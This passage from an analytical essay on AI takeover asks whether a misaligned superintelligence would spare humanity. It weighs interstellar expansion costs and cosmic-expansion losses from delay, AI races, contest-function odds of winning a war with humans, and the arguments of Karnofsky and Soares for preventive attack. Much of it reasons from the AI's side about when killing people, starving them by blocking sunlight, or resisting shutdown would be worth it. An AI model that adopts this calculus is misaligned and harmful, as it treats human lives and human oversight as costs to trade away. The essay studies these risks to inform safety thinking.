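where c is the speed of light. (This γ is the Lorentz factor of relativity, and has nothing to do with the discount factor that shares its letter.) At 50% of light speed each kilogram needs 1.4 × 10^16 joules, at 80% it needs 6.0 × 10^16, and at 99% it needs 5.5 × 10^17. Going from 80% to 99% adds less than a quarter to the speed but takes nine times as much energy.

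Accelerating a one-tonne probe to 80% of light speed takes about 6 × 10^19 joules, which is as much energy as humanity uses in five weeks or the Sun emits in about 0.16 microseconds.

The real figure would be higher, because power stations and launchers waste energy. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) assumes that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launcher passes half of that on to the probe. The AI would then need six times as much sunlight as the formula gives, or about a millionth of a second's worth.

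Braking adds far more. A probe that flies straight through a galaxy builds nothing there, and if it stops with a rocket it has to carry the fuel from home. It also needs fuel to slow down the rest of the fuel, so the mass grows exponentially:

launch mass / arriving mass = exp[(c/u) × artanh(v/c)],

where u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust. A perfect rocket, with an exhaust of pure light, would triple the launch mass of a probe travelling at 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion rocket has an exhaust speed of about 8.4% of light speed, which multiplies the mass by about 450,000. To deliver one tonne, the AI would have to launch 450,000 tonnes. The kinetic energy alone would equal more than 40,000 years of present human energy use, yet the whole launch, losses included, would take less than half a second of sunlight. No human institution could pay for such a probe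 today, but an AI with a Dyson swarm could launch one easily.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

To investigate why no aliens have reached Earth, Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how humans could settle other galaxies. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the power launches material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing the material or is lost as heat. Half of the material becomes new collectors, which take five years to build and move into orbit around the Sun. These beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. They calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

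The growth rate explains this implausible-sounding speed. On these assumptions, a square kilometre of panels supplies enough energy in five years to lift the rock for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors. Six such rounds of growth are enough to surround the Sun with collectors. If lifting each kilogram took ten times as much energy, the work would take only about 16 years longer.

The resulting Dyson swarm consists mostly of thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. It weighs about four kilograms per square metre and uses less than a thousandth of the planets' total mass.

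Each probe carries a self-copying machine, which Armstrong and Sandberg call a replicator, that weighs 30 grams including its AI and manipulator arms. They justify the size by comparing it to an acorn, which weighs about a gram and can build an oak tree that makes more acorns. They also consider a 500-tonne replicator, taken from a detailed design that Robert Freitas published in 1980 using much more conservative technology.

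Electromagnetic guns launch at least two probes directly to every galaxy within reach. A replicator that arrives lands on an asteroid or planet, builds another Dyson swarm and sends probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Because the first wave does not hop from one galaxy to the next, two or three generations of machines could settle nearly every reachable star.

| Speed | Braking rocket | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Galaxies in reach | Sunlight for all launches, 30 g | Sunlight for all launches, 500 t |
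|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the paper's title are the time the swarm would need to power the launches at 80% of light speed, if all its energy went to them. This excludes the three decades of construction and the billions of years of flight.

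### Which of these numbers can be trusted?

Nobody has built a machine of any size that can copy itself from raw rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does and to automate any task they can perform. A superintelligence would presumably be better placed than humans to do both, but this is an assumption about its abilities. The physics shows only that enough energy and material are available.

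Armstrong and Sandberg name rocket efficiency and dust as the weakest parts of the design. Rocket efficiency matters so much because exhaust speed is in the exponent of the rocket equation. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a later study of very fast expansion, uses a fusion exhaust speed of 11.9% of light speed, which would cut the six hours to about seven minutes. An exhaust half as fast as in the original design would raise them to about 285 years. Other ways of braking could make the rocket largely unnecessary. For example, a magnetic sail would slow the probe by pushing against the target galaxy's magnetic field, but Armstrong and Sandberg leave such methods out to keep their estimate conservative.

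Dust is harder to deal with. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a hand grenade, and the design treats anything heavier as fatal. To expect one probe to arrive, the AI has to launch

e^(dAρ)

probes, where d is the length of the journey, A is the area of the probe's front, and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. Armstrong and Sandberg get about 31 for the most distant galaxies and allow 40 per galaxy. The slower probes need fewer than two, so they send a pair to each.

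These low numbers depend on each probe having a front of only one square centimetre. That's conceivable for a five-kilogram probe, but a 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. The number of spares needed grows exponentially with both the area of the front and the amount of dust, so a wider probe couldn't rely on spares and would need a shield that kept working across billions of light years. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that if space held ten times as many large dust grains, even getting beyond our own group of galaxies could be a problem.

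In a later study, Sandberg finds that a few spare probes are enough up to some distance and speed, but beyond that the required number grows without limit. The thin gas between the stars would also deliver about 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of a probe travelling at 87% of light speed. He thinks a thick shield could handle the gas at moderate speeds.

His study also includes one improvement to the original design. As space expands, a coasting probe loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. A probe launched at 50% of light speed would get 86% further if it stopped every billion years, gathered resources and accelerated again. Because the number of galaxies in reach grows with the cube of the distance, the probe could reach more than six times as many, about the same number as a probe launched once at 80% of light speed.

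The exact number of hours or galaxies is therefore very uncertain. We can be much more confident that launching would use up only a small part of what the AI could gain, because even 11,400 years of sunlight is a tiny part of what the Sun will emit. If shielding turned out to be impossible at high speeds, the AI would have to travel more slowly, and at 10% of light speed it could reach only about a thousandth of what it could reach at nearly the speed of light.

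### How much does a year of waiting lose?

Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that, because the expansion of space is accelerating, light leaving Earth now will never reach galaxies currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Armstrong and Sandberg count fewer reachable galaxies for probes launched at 99% of light speed, partly because they assume that galaxies are sparser and partly because their probes slow down.

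Each year the limit moves inwards by about one light year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost in a year is

3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10.

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year.

| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|
| One day | 5.5 × 10^-13 |
| One month | 1.7 × 10^-11 |
| One year | 2 × 10^-10 |
| One million years | 0.02% |
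| 100 million years | 2% |
| One billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Ord finds that these shares are nearly the same for any probe travelling at 2% of light speed or faster. Slower probes have a smaller reach to begin with, but it shrinks at nearly the same relative rate. An AI could therefore work out the share it would lose by waiting without knowing how fast its probes would eventually be.

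The rate makes Christiano's guess easier to judge. Starting the expansion a little less than two days earlier gains a trillionth, and starting five years earlier gains a billionth. He expected working around humans to delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, and a month is well inside that range. The next section considers whether a month is realistic.

Delay also matters far more than Earth's material to an AI that intends to settle everything it can reach. Ord estimates that the reachable galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with an average mass half that of the Sun. At his rate of loss, an average of one Earth mass of stars becomes unreachable every billionth of a second or less. If dismantling Earth delayed the launch by one second, such an AI would lose more matter than it gained.

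Even so, a year is cheap. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a desperate rush" into space because the relative loss is so slow. In his later paper he adds that waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in five billion. Sandberg makes a similar calculation for speed. A faster probe that leaves d years later still arrives first if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d,

where L is the distance and v₁ and v₂ are the slower and faster speeds. Over a billion light years, an increase of about a billionth of light speed justifies a year's wait.

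The same reasoning applies to a fight on Earth. If an AI could lower its risk of losing everything by more than one in five billion by preparing for another year, cosmic expansion would give it no reason to attack sooner. It might still hurry because it feared that humans would switch it off, because it discounted the future steeply, or because it had rivals in space.

All of these figures depend on the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that drives the acceleration has a constant density. Ord points out that physicists haven't excluded the alternatives. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach, and the AI would lose much less by waiting. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart, and the AI would have more reason to hurry.

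### Are distant galaxies worth anything to the AI?

An AI that put no value on distant galaxies would lose nothing when they moved out of reach. It might not value them because travel would take so long. Ord calculates that even near the speed of light, probes would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 60 billion to reach 90% of them, compared with the universe's current age of 13.8 billion years. But many stars would still be burning when the probes arrived, and stars give off less than a thousandth of their mass as light. A patient AI that could get energy from the remaining mass would still have almost all of it to use.

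Communication is a more serious limit. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance that light can still cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a budget. A probe that travels at a fraction v of light speed to a galaxy at distance R uses up R/v of the budget. A message home uses up another R. The most distant settlement that can still announce its arrival is therefore at

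R = 16.6 × v / (1 + v) billion light years,

and the region inside that distance makes up 1/(1 + v)³ of everything the expansion finally reaches. At 26% of light speed, that is half. At 80% it is about 17%, and close to light speed it is one eighth. If the settlement also has to receive a reply, the share close to light speed falls to one twenty-seventh. Olson compares settling the region beyond the limit to settling the inside of a black hole, because nothing that happens there can ever affect home.

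Whether this matters depends on what the AI wants. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still settle the cosmos, because it could use the extra resources for computers and defences. Olson answers that settlements beyond the limit could not help with either, so such an AI would presumably stop there. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would keep expanding, because distant paperclips would count toward its goal even if nobody at home ever heard about them.

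An AI that did stop would get as little as one-eighth of the total available to one that carried on, but each year of delay would still take the same share of it, one part in five billion. The share stays the same because the limit on messages is a fixed fraction of the distance that light can cover. Olson's result therefore weakens the case for settling the most distant galaxies, but it doesn't reduce the share lost to delay.

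Distant galaxies might be worth even less to an AI that wanted to finish one enormous calculation at home. Erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is still cooling. Computers in other groups of galaxies would have to send their results within about 150 billion years, before expansion isolated them, while computers in the AI's own group could wait for much lower temperatures. Ord estimates that computers in a billion galaxies, working before that deadline, might do only as much computation as those in a single galaxy could do 500 billion years from now. He cautions that computers may never work at such low temperatures.

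An AI that accepted this reasoning might want only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with ours. Cosmic expansion would not carry any of them out of reach, so the AI would lose only the starlight it didn't use while it waited. Each year the Sun gives off about seven parts in a hundred trillion of its mass as light, about 3,000 times less than Ord's rate. But if the AI could use only the light, not the rest of the Sun's mass, it would lose about one five-billionth of the remaining supply each year, which is close to Ord's rate, because the Sun has only around five billion years left.

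The goals of an AI's successors might also drift. In Gans's model, a paperclip AI hesitated to switch on a single power-seeking helper. An AI that settled the universe would create hundreds of millions of distant successors, most of which it could never correct. Armstrong and Sandberg think that direct flights reduce the danger because they take only two or three generations of machines, which gives goals fewer chances to change than the thousands of generations that short hops would require. Direct flights protect against copying errors, but each settlement's goals could still change over the billions of years that followed. Olson observes that the expansion could continue even if goals changed completely, as long as each settlement had its own reason to take the next galaxy. But the first AI would gain nothing from galaxies that its successors used for something else.

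Even if a misaligned superintelligence expected only one settlement in a thousand to keep its goals, it would still value the distant galaxies far more than anything in the solar system. By delaying, it would still lose almost the same share of what it could gain. Earth's material would be important by comparison only if far fewer than one settlement in a thousand kept those goals, even among settlements near Earth.

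## Why not leave Earth alone and build elsewhere?

An AI that wanted distant galaxies would still have to begin on Earth, because all the mines, power stations and chip factories it could use are here. Asteroids contain a lot of metal, but people mine iron in Australia because it is much easier to reach. A superintelligence would find it easier than humans do to reach space, but also to mine in Australia.

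Humans would get in the AI's way most at the beginning, when their needs take up a large share of the resources within its reach. How much this matters depends on how long the AI has to keep growing on Earth before its machines in space no longer need supplies from there.

### How far away is independence from Earth?

Companies' plans to put AI data centres in orbit give a rough idea of the prospects for building off Earth. In late November 2026 the US communications regulator approved a plan by the rocket company SpaceX for a million satellites, according to *Waste Not, Want Not* (2026), an opinion column in PJ Media. The column predicts that launches will begin in 2027.

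Launch cost used to be the obvious obstacle to building in space. *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000* (Brown, 2026) gives the price in its title for the Space Shuttle era and a few thousand dollars for today, though the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. A price below $100 per kilogram would require fully reusable rockets that fly often with full loads. The price could in principle fall much further, because lifting a kilogram into low orbit takes about nine kilowatt-hours, or around a dollar of electricity. Real rockets use many times that much energy, but most of the launch price pays for hardware and people.

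In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that a data centre in orbit would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt of computing. To compete with a data centre on the ground, it could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. The launch alone costs about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) uses the same cost limit and concludes that moving immediately to large data centres in orbit is impractical.

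Other estimates vary widely, partly because they assume different weights. BCG, a consultancy, puts the cost of launching one gigawatt of computing at $30 billion with today's rockets, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, expects $2 billion with SpaceX's new rocket, Starship, but uses a figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt from Elon Musk, the company's head. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it would cost $8 billion, still well below the $35 billion to $60 billion that van Berkel gives for building a gigawatt data centre on the ground.

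Launch is only part of the cost of putting data centers in orbit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, in a press release carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), estimates that one gigawatt of capacity in orbit would cost $170 billion, more than three times as much as on Earth. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports a later calculation by Turyshev in which orbit remains 19% to 29% more expensive even if launch falls to $100 per kilogram. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* gives a more favorable view of orbit. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces roughly three to five times as much energy as it would on the ground. Orbit could therefore become the cheaper option if launch costs fell far enough, though by then the supply of chips might be the limit.

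These prices come from a human economy, and an AI that had seized the factories wouldn't pay them. The need for spare parts is a better measure of whether orbital data centers could run independently of Earth. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that each megawatt would need about 6.6 tonnes of supplies and 400 maintenance operations a year. Tomaswick reports a later figure of 12,000 tonnes a year for a gigawatt, nearly twice that rate. Cheap launch would let an AI put more machines in orbit, but all their supplies would still come from factories on Earth.

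To become independent, the AI would need industry in space that could make everything it used, including chips. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for a Dyson swarm starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would weigh about 14,000 tonnes if they were as heavy as ordinary rooftop panels. That is similar to the lighter estimates for a single gigawatt of computing in orbit, though Mercury is much harder to reach. The self-copying factory that would have to go with the panels may be a bigger obstacle than the weight of the first shipment. A superintelligence might design such a factory in weeks, or it might need years of growth on Earth first. Nobody knows which, and the danger to people is much greater in the second case.

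### How people could die as a by-product

A fully automated economy could double its output in about a year with existing technology, or in well under two years with construction delays included, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder used US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how quickly such an economy could copy itself. Today's economy can't grow this fast because extra factories would have no workers, but an automated economy could build its own workers. Binder expects a slower start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

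Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20,000 gigawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120 million gigawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled six times, industry would give off about 1% as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, which would warm the planet roughly as much as the carbon dioxide humans have added to the air. After thirteen doublings, industry would heat Earth more than the Sun does. Machines could be built to work at temperatures that would kill people, so the AI might not need to stop before Earth became too hot for people to survive. Burning coal and gas would do damage sooner than waste heat, and Binder expects their effect on the climate to limit their use before supplies run out.

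Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because they use sunlight that mostly warms Earth anyway. But they would take up land. If panels turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, supplying all the energy humanity uses now would take an area about the size of France. If energy use doubled six or seven times, the panels would cover as much land as all the world's farms.

An AI could kill people by heating or shading the planet, even if it had no wish to harm anyone. People would die from the heat or from failed harvests long before industry boiled the oceans, the later stage Greenblatt describes. Boiling the oceans away would take about 4 × 10^27 joules. That is around 700 years of heat equal to all the sunlight that reaches Earth, even if none of it escaped into space. An AI that moved its collectors into space could also starve people by blocking sunlight, since stored food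 would last only months.

### How much time would sparing humans take?

Suppose the AI sets aside a share f of the economy it starts with, and uses that part to keep people alive. The rest doubles every T years. After t years the AI has

(1 − f) × 2^(t/T)

times the original economy, where it could have had 2^(t/T). To catch up, it needs an extra time d in which its part grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Setting 2^(d/T) equal to that factor gives

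d = T × log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

Setting aside 5% of an economy that doubles every year would delay its growth by about 27 days. The delay doesn't get longer as the economy grows, because the part set aside stays the same size. After ten doublings, that part would be about 0.005% of the whole.

| Share set aside | Doubling every month | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
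| 5% | 2 days | 27 days | 54 days |
| 34% | 18 days | 7 months | 14 months |
| 50% | 1 month | 1 year | 2 years |
| 80% | 10 weeks | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |

The right value of f is hard to choose. If eight billion people lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, they would fill about 4% of Earth's land. But farms now cover about 34% of the land, or 44% of the habitable part, and it would take years to grow the same food on much less. Land isn't the same as economic output, and the AI's first factories would need little land. Binder estimates that people consume an even larger share of output, about four-fifths. They could survive on far less, though many would probably die if the cut were sudden.

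A share of resources that sounds generous in the long run can therefore be too small to keep people alive at the start. One ten-thousandth of the galaxies that an AI could reach is about two million galaxies, but the same share of Earth's land is an area half the size of Belgium. If people had to live on that land while the AI built its first factories, they would starve long before they could receive their share of space.

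Greenblatt and Christiano reached their estimates without this formula. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. With yearly doubling, setting aside about 5% causes a month's delay and setting aside half causes a year's, so his guesses and Christiano's similar one look reasonable. Christiano added that people with views like MIRI's should expect a delay of hours or days, because they think an AI would grow much faster. This fits the formula, in which the delay is proportional to the doubling time.

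At Ord's rate of one part in five billion a year, a 27-day delay would lose about one part in 70 billion of reachable resources. That loss is at least a million billion times Earth's share of the matter in the reachable galaxies, so for an AI that intends to settle them all, almost all of G comes from the time saved.

That gain is still tiny, because even the longest delay in the table loses slightly less than a billionth of reachable resources. Greenblatt also thinks that preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of them. He suggests that the AI could keep people only as uploads, meaning scanned brains that run on computers, which would use about a trillionth or perhaps less, though many people would regard that as dying.

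### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that sparing humans makes the AI's economy smaller at the start but doesn't slow its growth. If people received a fixed share of output forever, their part would grow with the economy and the delay would keep getting longer. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests only half its output would double every 20 months. Ten doublings would take almost 17 years, compared with ten years for an economy that doubles yearly. Setting aside half only once would delay the AI by one year. Keeping the present population alive doesn't require doubling its food supply every year, so a fixed amount seems closer than a fixed share to what an AI with a slight preference for human survival would provide.

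Protecting the climate could slow growth more directly. Binder estimates that an economy without fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every year. Over ten doublings, that could add a delay of nearly a decade, which would lose two billionths of reachable resources.

A limit on waste heat might cause a longer delay. If the AI kept its heat on Earth below 1% of absorbed sunlight, most of its industry on the ground would have to stop growing after about six doublings. This would hardly matter if its factories in space could already copy themselves. Otherwise, the AI would have to wait until they could, and we can't use the formula to estimate how long that would take. Even a fifty-year delay would lose only a hundred-millionth of what the AI could reach, but that loss is well above Greenblatt's estimate.

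At first, sparing people could even save time. Binder thinks the first years of an automation boom might draw more people into factories, because there would be too few robots. An AI that took over at that stage would slow its own expansion by killing its workforce. Once it had enough robots, it would no longer have this reason to spare people.

Impatience changes the result more than any of these complications. An AI that discounted the future by 10% a year would treat a 27-day delay as a loss of about 0.7% of everything it wanted, hundreds of millions of times what a patient AI would lose. A slight preference for human survival wouldn't outweigh that loss. However, Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience also make an AI less interested in a takeover that pays off slowly and more willing to accept a deal.

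### Would an AI soon want different things?

The forum post *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* argues that a superintelligence would leave the human economy rather than absorb it. As it advanced, it would want materials and forms of computing that mean nothing to people. It would move to orbit, the deep ocean or asteroids, where it could get them without conflict. People would go back to trading with one another, and their descendants might feel as if the superintelligence had never existed. On this view, the greatest danger comes from governments or companies that try to keep the AI working inside the human economy, because they would force it to compete for the things people need.

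The argument that an AI would build elsewhere is partly plausible. Orbit has more sunlight and doesn't overheat as a crowded planet would, so an AI would have good reasons to move most of its industry there eventually. But an AI with strange tastes would still need energy and matter to satisfy them, just as people who value art and the internet still need farms and mines. The argument also relies on conflict being wasteful, but darkening the sky or covering farmland might involve very little conflict if people couldn't resist.

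Timing is a bigger problem. One commenter on the post suggested that a superintelligence might block out the Sun for "a year or ten" to get more computing power, and only then learn how to do without Earth. The author agreed that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that the model would fail if the AI ran short of resources before it had developed alternatives. An AI that starts with Earth's factories is likely to face that shortage. Separation may be the eventual outcome, but people would have to survive the superintelligence's first years to benefit from it. The author concluded that it would be best not to build one.

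### Races between AIs

The delay matters little to an AI with no rivals. Suppose instead that two AIs each control half of an automated economy and will eventually divide everything in proportion to what each has built. If the first sets aside 5% of its half for humans and the second sets aside nothing, the first AI's share of the total falls from 50% to 48.7%. That loss of 1.3% of everything is about a billion times what a single AI would lose from the same 27-day delay. If the stronger side could destroy the weaker one, even a small disadvantage might be fatal.

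Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, including of weapons. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output for this reason, so the pressure to neglect human needs could begin while humans are still in charge.

The pressure is strongest on Earth and in the solar system. A head start matters less for distant galaxies, because a slightly faster probe can make up for a late launch. But an AI that lost the industrial race at home might never get to launch one.

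If both AIs set aside the same share for humans, neither would fall behind, and together they would lose only the usual 27 days. They would need an agreement that each could check, like the ones countries make to limit pollution. Greenblatt treats a race between AIs that can't coordinate as one of the main cases where a slight preference for human survival wouldn't be enough. It wouldn't help much if some AIs disliked fast growth, because the others would expand anyway unless someone stopped them.

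Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts they would fight over resources for long, because he thinks a single AI could fairly easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, a winner with even a slight reason to spare humans could safely do so once its rivals were gone.

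## What could humans make a seizure cost?

An AI that had beaten its rivals would still have to deal with humans, who would have strong reason to resist once it began covering their farmland or darkening their sky. Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose, but according to a Lawfare review, their book does not conclusively settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

Human strength raises C, the conflict cost in the decision rule, which counts against force. It also raises T, which counts in favour of force, because people who can hurt an AI in a war can also hurt it later if it leaves them alone.

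### What could humans do?

An AI needs computers and electricity. While it runs in a company's or government's data centres, the owners can turn it off. Once it has its own computers and power stations, people would have to capture or destroy them to stop it.

People could also refuse to work. The Spectator reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. Mines, power grids and chip factories need staff, though a strike would matter less as robots took over the jobs.

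Destroying industry would harm an AI even if its computers survived, because it couldn't replace worn-out parts. But this would be a terrible choice for humans, who need much of the same industry to feed themselves, and it would achieve little once the AI's factories in space could copy themselves.

Armies could attack the AI's machines directly. They would have the best chance early on. If an automated economy doubled every year and the human one didn't grow, the AI's production of weapons would rise a thousandfold in ten years.

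Humans could also build a second superintelligence, though the first could try to deny them the chips, power and time they would need. A rival could be dangerous to the first AI even when human armies no longer were, because it might eventually think as well as the first AI. But it wouldn't necessarily help the people who built it. One commenter on Soares's post pointed out that several AIs could agree to divide the universe among themselves and leave humanity out.

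All of these options work better early, so humans would have a reason to act before the AI grew stronger. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) distinguishes preventive wars, which one side starts to stop a long-term shift in the balance of power, from preemptive wars, which one side starts to forestall an immediate attack. Humans watching an AI grow stronger would have a preventive motive, and an AI that expected them to attack would have a preemptive motive if striking first gave it an advantage. Unless they reached a settlement, which the next section considers, the two sides could go to war even if both preferred peace and the AI had no interest in Earth's materials.

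### How likely would the AI be to lose?

Economists describe fights with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review the versions that researchers use for wars, lawsuits, patent races and sport. A common one, adjusted for sides that are not equally effective, is

AI's chance of winning = (aE)^m / [(aE)^m + (bH)^m].

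E is the AI's effort and H is the humans' effort, measured in the same units, such as the machines and people each side commits. a and b measure how effective each side's effort is. The exponent m determines how reliably the stronger side wins. If m is close to zero, the outcome is almost random, and if m is very large, the stronger side nearly always wins.

If the AI and humanity are equally effective and make the same effort, the AI has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the value of m. If it would lose everything in a defeat, its expected loss is half of all reachable resources. If Earth is worth a billionth of those resources, that loss is 500 million times what the AI could gain.

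Now suppose that the AI is a thousand times as effective, with m at 1. Its chance of winning rises to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, but it would still have an expected loss of about a thousandth of everything it could ever have, which is a million times what Earth is worth to it.

The next table gives the AI's chance of losing for other values. The AI's advantage is its effort times its effectiveness, divided by the same product for humans.

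| AI's advantage | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 times | 1 in 11 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million times | 1 in a million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10^18 |

The AI would need a thousandfold advantage to break even on a fight for Earth's resources if m is 3, and a billionfold advantage if m is 1. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) points out that the standard equations of military combat, which go back to Frederick Lanchester in 1916, are the extreme case in which m is infinite. The stronger side, counting both size and fighting effectiveness, is then certain to win, so the AI would risk nothing even if it were only slightly stronger.

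Hirshleifer also proposes a version in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts instead of their ratio:

AI's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × lead)),

where the lead is the AI's effort minus the humans' and k is a constant. If some lead gives the AI a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing, twice that lead makes the chance one in a million, and three times makes it one in a billion. In the ratio version with m at 1, the same improvement takes a million times the advantage.

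He thinks the ratio version suits an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed. The difference version suits fights with refuges, poor information and tired victors, in which the loser may keep something. Humans would have plenty of places to hide, but machines might not tire of looking for them. In one of his examples, the weaker side values the prize only a quarter as much as its opponent does, so it makes no effort, yet it still gets about 7% of the prize. In a war over Earth, humans would have more at stake than the AI. They would be fighting for their lives, while the AI might be fighting for a billionth of what it could have, so they would have reason to commit everything. But an AI with a millionfold advantage could win while committing very little.

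Nobody knows which formula would describe a war with a superintelligence. Historians have records of many wars, but far too few to measure a chance of one in a billion. An AI might calculate such odds better than humans, but it would have no experience of a war like this either. The formulas are useful mainly because they show that an AI could be almost certain to win and still face far too much risk to make fighting for Earth's resources worthwhile.

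### Comparing the risks with the material

Assuming again that Earth is worth a billionth of everything the AI could gain, a fight for Earth's resources alone is not worth it if it raises the chance of losing everything by more than one in a billion. Only the added risk counts, because leaving humans alone also carries some risk.

Humans could make war a bad choice for the AI without winning it. At Ord's rate, a war that delayed the AI's expansion by five years would lose the AI as much as it stood to gain. War is an even worse choice if the AI mainly wants to save time. If sparing humans would delay its expansion by 27 days, a war that caused a longer delay would leave it worse off, even if it was certain to win.

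The same arithmetic can give the AI a reason to kill people. Suppose that a war would give the AI a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, but that humans, if left alone, would have a one-in-100,000 chance of eventually destroying it. Attacking would lower the AI's risk by nine in a million, which is worth 9,000 times as much to it as Earth. In either case, the value of Earth's material is too small to change the decision unless the two risks differ by less than about one in a billion.

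The AI would take the risk of war only once, while the risk from surviving humans would build up over time. A yearly risk of one in a trillion adds up to one in a billion after a thousand years, which is a short time for an AI that plans to cross billions of light years. But the risk would add up like this only if humans stayed as dangerous as they were at the start. An AI with factories around other stars would lose only a small part of what it had if humans somehow defeated it on Earth.

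An AI could also make a war safer for itself by waiting. With m at 1, if its strength doubled every year and humans grew no stronger, a thousandfold advantage would become a billionfold one in about 20 years. The AI could expand into space during those years, so it would lose little by waiting beyond what it gave up to spare humans. Humans would therefore be safer for a while, but they couldn't rely on the same protection later.

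### Could AIs win by numbers?

The AI could have an advantage even without superior technology. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He imagines an AI, developed around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer could do.

Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power used to train one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to buy or rent more hardware, and research how to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks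 their number could quickly reach billions.

Karnofsky accepts that people could make a takeover harder by unplugging the servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find some way to protect itself, especially if the AIs that humans turned to for help sided with it. He also doubts that having AIs spread across many companies and governments would keep humans safe. If the AIs were willing to work together, the outcome would depend on their combined strength relative to that of humans. He doesn't expect warning signs to be enough either, because people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

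Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would coordinate against humanity, which is a large assumption. Copies of a single AI might well have the same goals, but AIs from competing companies might not, and some could fight for humans. If the AIs do work together, his numbers are still alarming, because humans might not coordinate as well.

However, trying to beat humanity this way would be a big gamble. Suppose AIs equal in number to 10% of the world's workforce fought all of it, each AI was as effective as one worker, and m was 1. The AIs would have a 9% chance of winning, or 91% if they outnumbered workers ten to one. Their odds would be better if humanity was divided or slow to react, but they would have to be far better to justify a war for Earth's material. Karnofsky's argument shows that AIs might not have to be superintelligent to take over, but not that they could do it safely enough for Earth's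 resources to be a sufficient reason.

### The second superintelligence

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives a reason for removing humans that doesn't depend on what Earth contains. He argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might not threaten the first AI, but a second one could. The first AI could try to make all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand any rival, but Soares thinks taking humans apart would probably be easier. He adds in a footnote that it would also be easier than watching everyone closely enough to stop such a project, since people would try to evade the surveillance. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, attacking humans for this reason would be a preventive war.

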